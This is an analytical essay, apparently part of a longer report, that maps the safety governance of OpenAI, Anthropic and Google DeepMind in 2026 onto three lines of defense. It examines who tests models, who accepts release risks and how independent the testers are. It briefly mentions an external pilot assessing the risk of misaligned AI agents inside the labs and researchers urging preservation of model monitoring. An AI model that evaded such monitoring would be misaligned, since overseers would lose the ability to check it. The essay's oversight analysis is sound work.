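Journalists have seen some of OpenAI's internal memos, which makes it the easiest of the three companies to check, but it is also the hardest to keep up with. Schuett treated its Preparedness team as an exception among research companies, which otherwise had no risk team. OpenAI set up the team in December 2023 to track and reduce catastrophic risks from its models. Under the first (beta) version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the team would do research, evaluations, monitoring and forecasting, and regularly send reports with recommendations to the Safety Advisory Group. This is second-line work, apart from any safeguards the team designed itself, because the team measured risks and gave advice while others made the decisions.

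Under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, "OpenAI Leadership" approves or rejects the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. That makes the group second line and the leadership first line. OpenAI (2025) told governments before the Paris AI summit that the committee can delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring agreements, the committee can also require the company to reduce a risk.

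An outside map of OpenAI is weak where it lists the risk owner as "OpenAI Leadership", which is a group. If the leadership rejects a recommendation, an outsider can't tell which person accepted the risk, and a member of staff may not know whom to ask to stop the launch. OpenAI may well record internally who accepted the risk.

The leadership under the Safety Advisory Group changed often. OpenAI moved the first head of Preparedness, Aleksander Mądry, to other work in July 2024, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had stepped down by April 2025. A spokesperson then told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work and that OpenAI had consolidated all governance under the Safety Advisory Group, whose leaders serve one-year terms. The work was therefore spread across teams more than a year before anyone reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team. The team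 had a head again from February 2026, Dylan Scandinaro, according to the site of Fame Systems, an IT company, which summarises Financial Times reporting.

By then, safety and research already shared a manager. Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* (2026) cites a report by The Information that safety now reported to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and security to Greg Brockman, the company's president. Intelligibberish is an obscure site, but its account fits what happened in July, when Chen told the safety teams about their new manager. The site also mentions critics who say that a CRO traditionally manages downside exposure, but that describes a chief risk officer. Chen runs research, the part of the company that creates the risk, so anyone reading an AI company's chart should check what "CRO" stands for.

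Responsibilities were also mixed one level down. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that the work of Johannes Heidecke, who ran safety systems from 2024, covered model alignment, rule-based reward systems (which train a model by scoring its answers against written rules) and evaluations of dangerous capabilities. He was therefore responsible for both safeguards and some of the tests that might find them inadequate.

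OpenAI's earlier closures of safety teams matter less to the map than to the company's reputation. The Superalignment team, which OpenAI closed in May 2024, researched how to safely build AI smarter than humans, and most of that research falls outside the three lines. The Mission Alignment team promoted the company's goal of making advanced AI benefit everyone. When OpenAI closed it in early 2026, its seven members moved to other teams, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported, and its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". Neither team appears to have had a formal duty to challenge a launch, so closing them probably did not weaken OpenAI's second line, even if the company lost valuable people and research.

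### The July merger and Chen's reasons for it

In July 2026, Heidecke told staff that he was leaving. Zeff, a reporter at Wired, saw the memo in which Chen explained the new structure. Mia Glaese, a vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety, and the safety teams would report to her. Saachi Jain would run safety systems under Glaese as interim head. Glaese reports to Chen, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, an article in the critical newsletter AI Datum Point.

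The table shows where the work sat before and after the July and August changes. Entries marked "Inferred" follow from published duties, but no one has stated them.

| Activity | Early July 2026 | Late August 2026 | Line, judged by activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train and align models | Research teams under Chen, with Glaese as head of alignment | Research teams under Chen, with Glaese over both alignment and safety | First |
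| Build safeguards | Safety systems, under Heidecke | Safety systems, under Jain, who reports to Glaese | First |
| Test for dangerous abilities | Preparedness, led by Scandinaro, within Heidecke's area (inferred) | Leaders for separate subjects, under Jain | Second |
| Compare results across subjects | Scandinaro (inferred) | Jain (inferred) | Second |
| Recommend safeguards | Safety Advisory Group | Safety Advisory Group | Second |
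| Accept or reject the recommendation | OpenAI's leadership | OpenAI's leadership | First |
| Defend systems and model weights | Security, under Brockman | Security, under Brockman (inferred) | Mostly first |
| Oversee safety decisions | Safety and Security Committee | Safety and Security Committee | The board |

The merger changed the reporting lines less than the headlines suggested. The people who test models and the people who train them still have a common manager in Chen, as they did before. But the testers now share a closer manager, Glaese, with the alignment researchers. If Jain's staff find that an alignment method doesn't work, their criticism goes first to the executive responsible for the method.

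One of Chen's two reasons for the merger, given in a statement to Wired, was that it was important for safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. This is a good argument for the first-line part of the work. An engineer who builds a filter should know months ahead what the model will be able to do, and is more likely to hear about it from colleagues in the same department. The argument is weaker for the testers. They also benefit from arriving early, but their usefulness depends on whether they can take an unwelcome result past the executive who wants the launch, and the merger gives them no new route past Chen.

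Chen's other reason was speed. He wrote in the memo that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" with much shorter release cycles, which had made safety work harder to coordinate than ever. If the company releases a model every six weeks, testers who first hear about it when training ends will have to delay the launch or skip some tests. But teams can coordinate without sharing a manager. A calendar shared by both departments, and a rule that testers get a model at least three weeks before launch, would solve much of the problem.

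Separation is also more valuable when a company moves quickly. The executive with a release date to meet now decides how much time and how many people the safety teams get. The pressure predates the merger. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its time for safety testing from months to days. OpenAI told Obsolete that its safety practices remained rigorous and that such descriptions weren't very fair.

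Critics object that safety has lost its independence. AI Datum Point argues this from the chain of managers and adds that the change puts safety further from the decisions that set the pace of releases. Judged by reporting lines, the critics are right that the testers lack independence, but less convincing about when they lost it. Safety already reported to Chen in the spring, and Stan counts the merger as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had folded its safety organisation into a structure under a research lead. AI Datum Point and Chen can both be right about safety's distance from decisions. Jain is one step further from Chen than Heidecke apparently was, but Glaese, one step below Chen, can now speak for safety whenever her group plans a model.

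OpenAI could keep most of what Chen wanted and still pass the check. The staff who build safeguards would stay with Glaese. The people who test for dangerous abilities, perhaps a few dozen, would move to an executive outside research and product who could take a disagreement to the Safety and Security Committee. Some of them would still sit with the training teams, and the company would have to make sure they kept their access to good information, since losing it is the usual drawback of such a move.

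OpenAI has a practical reason to consider this. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework that, according to OpenAI (2026), shows how its practices align with a Californian law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice. The code describes a division of responsibilities in which the executive in charge of support and monitoring can't also be responsible for research, so neither Chen nor Glaese could fill that post. If OpenAI relies on that division, someone else has to hold the post and have the staff to do the job.

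### The dispute over Preparedness

On August 17, 2026, The Next Web relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied it the next day. A spokesperson said the company had "strong research leaders" for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. According to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), the only change was that Scandinaro no longer led the team. Engadget apologised for its earlier version. The Next Web kept its article and put OpenAI's denial above it, and Constantin noted there that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its story.

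Despite the denial, both accounts have senior staff responsible for separate subjects such as biology and cyber, and a team that no longer has its own head. The map depends on whether somebody is still doing each activity, not on whether the remaining group counts as a "team". Somebody is probably still doing the testing and the forecasting.

The activity most at risk is comparing the results. According to Constantin's article, no single team now has the whole picture. Suppose a new model is slightly better at finding software flaws and at planning laboratory work, and has become good at improving its own training code. Each of the three leaders might report a small change. Scandinaro, as head of Preparedness, would presumably have been responsible for combining these reports. That job now falls to Jain, who also runs the teams that build safeguards. She may do it very well, but if the combined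 results imply that the safeguards are too weak, she'll be judging her own department.

Her position was also uncertain. In July she was the interim head while OpenAI looked for a permanent one, according to Stan, and in August the spokesperson called her "our head of safety", without "interim". If she was still a candidate for the permanent job, Glaese and Chen were probably deciding whether she got it. A company shouldn't leave a reviewer in that position for long, even if everyone involved is fair.

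The contents page of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists four kinds of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The spokesperson named leaders for cyber, for biology and chemistry, and for self-improvement, which overlaps with loss of control, but named nobody for manipulation. Someone may still be responsible for it, since a statement to journalists isn't a complete list of duties. The framework's section on the allocation of responsibility for risk management may name that person.

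Scandinaro's new job might fill part of the gap. Fame Systems reports that he will focus on the safety of AI systems that develop their own successors, so he may be the self-improvement leader in the spokesperson's statement. If so, the former head of the whole subject now runs a third of it, and his knowledge of that third hasn't been lost.

### Security, and changes since October

Brockman took over OpenAI's product teams in April, when Fidji Simo, the executive in charge of them, went on medical leave, and he kept them when she stepped down in July, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). If the spring report about security still holds, the head of security and the heads of OpenAI's products all report to him, so a security objection to a product would go to the executive who runs that product.

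Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cites a source who said that Brockman hoped to overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses. This doesn't mean that he ignores security, but it does give him a commercial incentive, so the risk office, or whoever does that job at OpenAI, should be able to raise a security problem without going through him.

Several people who belonged on the map have left. Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired the Safety Advisory Group in 2025, left in July. The chair's term was one year and she had held it for about two months by April 2025, so OpenAI had probably already replaced her, and her departure may have left no gap. David Robinson's departure more likely left one. He helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for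 trial and error is over’*. He resigned in October 2026 and wrote in The Atlantic that the company was sprinting from launch to launch without enough care. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* reports that Robinson worked on the Safety Systems team. Someone who writes the standard on a team that also builds what it measures is in two lines of defense, unless he takes no part in the building. The more urgent question for OpenAI is who now writes the reports. Before the next launch, an auditor would want to know who succeeded him and whether that person can publish statements Glaese dislikes.

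The dismissal of three safety researchers in early October is harder to interpret. Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni published an open letter to board members, the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council, asking the company to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models and protect open discussion of safety. OpenAI said that the researchers had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information and that it hadn't dismissed them for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

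The researchers dispute the charge. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article with two co-authors, adds that Korbak had been a point of contact for one of the outside evaluators of the Hugging Face incident. It also relays Balesni's claim that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. An outsider can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has published little evidence and Koch and the co-authors, who help AI whistleblowers, aren't neutral.

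The case exposes a weakness whatever the answer is. Research leaders gave the company's public justification, and an evaluator's findings could embarrass them. A researcher who passes documents to an evaluator therefore works for people with an interest in what the evaluator sees, and any later discipline will look like retaliation even if it's fair. If the contact person reported to a head of internal audit or to the board committee, research leaders could still complain about a leak, but they wouldn't speak for the company about it.

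The embedded assessors OpenAI announced in November are outside the chart, so they don't change who reports to whom. The assessors' access rules may change what they hear. OpenAI told NPR that it has a process for giving assessors statements about things they have learned informally. That is better than having no way to use such information, but the assessor has to tell the company what an employee said before relying on it.

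### Anthropic

An outsider can assign Anthropic's teams to the three lines with some confidence based on the work they do. Their reporting lines are much harder to establish, and most of the placements below are inferences from published duties.

| Team or person | Main work | Line | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Science | Research on detecting and preventing misaligned behaviour | First where a method goes into Claude, otherwise outside the lines | Inferred |
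| Alignment Stress-Testing | Reviews the company's safety reports | Second | Duty published, its manager not named |
| Safeguards | Drafts usage rules, runs filters and acts against misuse | First, except for drafting the rules | Inferred |
| Frontier Red Team | Tests models for dangerous abilities, such as in cyber and biology | Second if it doesn't report to the model's owner | Inferred |
| Security | Protects weights, systems and staff accounts | First | Inferred |
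| Chief executive | Makes final decisions on safety reports | First | Published in 2024 |
| Responsible Scaling Officer | Makes final decisions with the chief executive | Second if the role is only a veto | Inferred |

Anthropic's record on ownership is mixed. It paused its cybersecurity tests in the summer, so somebody had the authority to stop them, but in its account the company doesn't name who could have stopped them in April, when a breach went unnoticed.

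Which line a review team belongs to depends on who manages it. If Anthropic's Frontier Red Team reports to the head of research, its threshold tests are first line, and the company depends on the Stress-Testing team to question them. If it reports to a policy executive, the tests can be second line, but the executive who argues for Anthropic's positions in Washington would also have influence over how alarming the results look. Neither arrangement is improper in itself, but they need different safeguards, and readers of Anthropic's safety reports can't tell which safeguards to expect unless the company says who manages the testers.

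The clearest example of an activity no one was responsible for is checking the outside test environment, which Anthropic and its contractor Irregular each misunderstood. Anthropic's outside testers are now supposed to confirm before a test that the environment is sealed. The map would be complete if one person at Anthropic had to receive that confirmation and could refuse to start the test without it.

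Safeguards is the team most likely to be in two lines, because it both drafts usage rules and enforces them. If a rule is hard to enforce, the easiest fix is to rewrite it. Anthropic also moved some product engineers temporarily to security work, which creates a smaller version of the same problem. An engineer on loan shouldn't test the defences of a product she helped build, and after she returns she shouldn't approve exceptions to the rules she wrote during the loan.

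### Google DeepMind

The map for Google DeepMind has to start with its parent company, Alphabet, which has an established internal audit department and a board that oversees many other businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such parent. It is unclear whether Alphabet's internal auditors have ever examined a Gemini model. If they haven't, the third line covers Alphabet's accounts but not its AI models.

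Below that level, the safety and alignment teams and the responsibility teams matter most. The safety and alignment teams work on making Gemini models behave as intended, which is first-line work by the reasoning used for alignment teams in general. They also research problems that more capable systems may pose, which falls outside the three lines by the same reasoning. The responsibility teams review projects and support the company's Responsibility and Safety Council, which is second-line work as long as project leads have to answer them. These placements are inferences from what the teams do.

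The early Gemini reports provide the best evidence of separation at any of the three companies, because the group that ran the assurance evaluations was outside model development. The group was most likely part of the responsibility teams, but this is an inference. It also isn't clear where the two reporting lines meet, though they must do so at or below the chief executive, Demis Hassabis. If they meet only at Hassabis, the testers have as much separation as a company can give people who aren't auditors.

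The division between the lines also depends on who decides whether each severe risk is acceptable. It is sound if the head of a product or of research decides, but if the Responsibility and Safety Council does, the council is in two lines. The signature on the record of one decision would show who made it. The same applies to the tracked capability levels that the company added in April 2026, which have increased the number of such decisions.

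METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. METR used this access to assess the risk of misaligned behaviour by AI agents working inside the companies. It noted that, except where it said otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The pilot provides external assurance on the models and how the companies use them. It doesn't replace a check on who reports to whom, and companies could take part whatever their reporting lines.

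### What a chart can't show

Reporting lines don't show how much influence a person has. Two people can hold the same post at the same company and have very different effects on a launch. A former senior OpenAI employee told Obsolete that Mądry, when he led Preparedness, had been the only person in a safety role with any power. Candela took over the post in July 2024, the same month OpenAI moved Mądry. An outsider can't tell from the formal structure whether the power came with the job.

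A reporting chart also doesn't show whether a team has the resources to do its work. Fortune reported that OpenAI's Superalignment team never received the computing power the company had promised it. A team with too little computing power can't run its experiments, however strong its mandate. A chart can also understate an executive's influence. A source told Axios that Brockman was meeting more customers and teams across the company than ever before, and an executive who does that affects decisions in departments that don't report to him.

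An organization chart can reveal some faults but can't show that a company is free of them. If a tester reports to the head of research, that is a problem however well the two get along. If she reports to a chief risk officer, the company still has to show that her objections have an effect. Useful evidence would include the last ten objections and what happened to each, the testing time her team requested and received, and how often the team learned of a launch only after the company had set the date. Only people inside the company, or auditors with access to its records, can collect this evidence.

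### The three companies compared

The comparison uses the latest published arrangements. OpenAI's column is the most detailed because changes to its structure leaked or became the subject of public dispute. The extra detail isn't evidence that its structure is worse in every respect.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who accepts the risk of a release? | "OpenAI Leadership", with no person named | The chief executive, with the Responsible Scaling Officer, as of 2024 | Unclear, though the company makes an explicit decision on severe risks |
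| Who tests for dangerous abilities? | Leaders for cyber, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement | Frontier Red Team (inferred) | A group outside model development, probably in the responsibility teams (inferred) |
| Where do the testers' and model builders' chains of managers meet? | At Chen, and at Glaese for alignment work | Unclear, but at the chief executive at the latest | Unclear, but at the chief executive at the latest |
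| Who questions the safety case inside management? | Safety Advisory Group | Alignment Stress-Testing team | Responsibility and Safety Council (inferred) |
| Who oversees this for the board? | Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a release | Safety and risk committee | Alphabet's board (inferred) |
| Is there internal audit of models? | Schuett found no internal audit function in 2024 | Schuett found no internal audit function in 2024 | Alphabet has internal auditors, but it is unclear whether they examine models |
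| Which fault is most likely? | Testers report to the research executives whose models they test | Nobody held the check on outside test environments before the summer of 2026 | One body may both question a severe risk and accept it (inferred) |
| How reliable is the map? | Good on reporting lines up to August 2026, weaker since | Fair on duties, poor on reporting lines | Poor on both, since much of it rests on reports from 2023 and 2024 |
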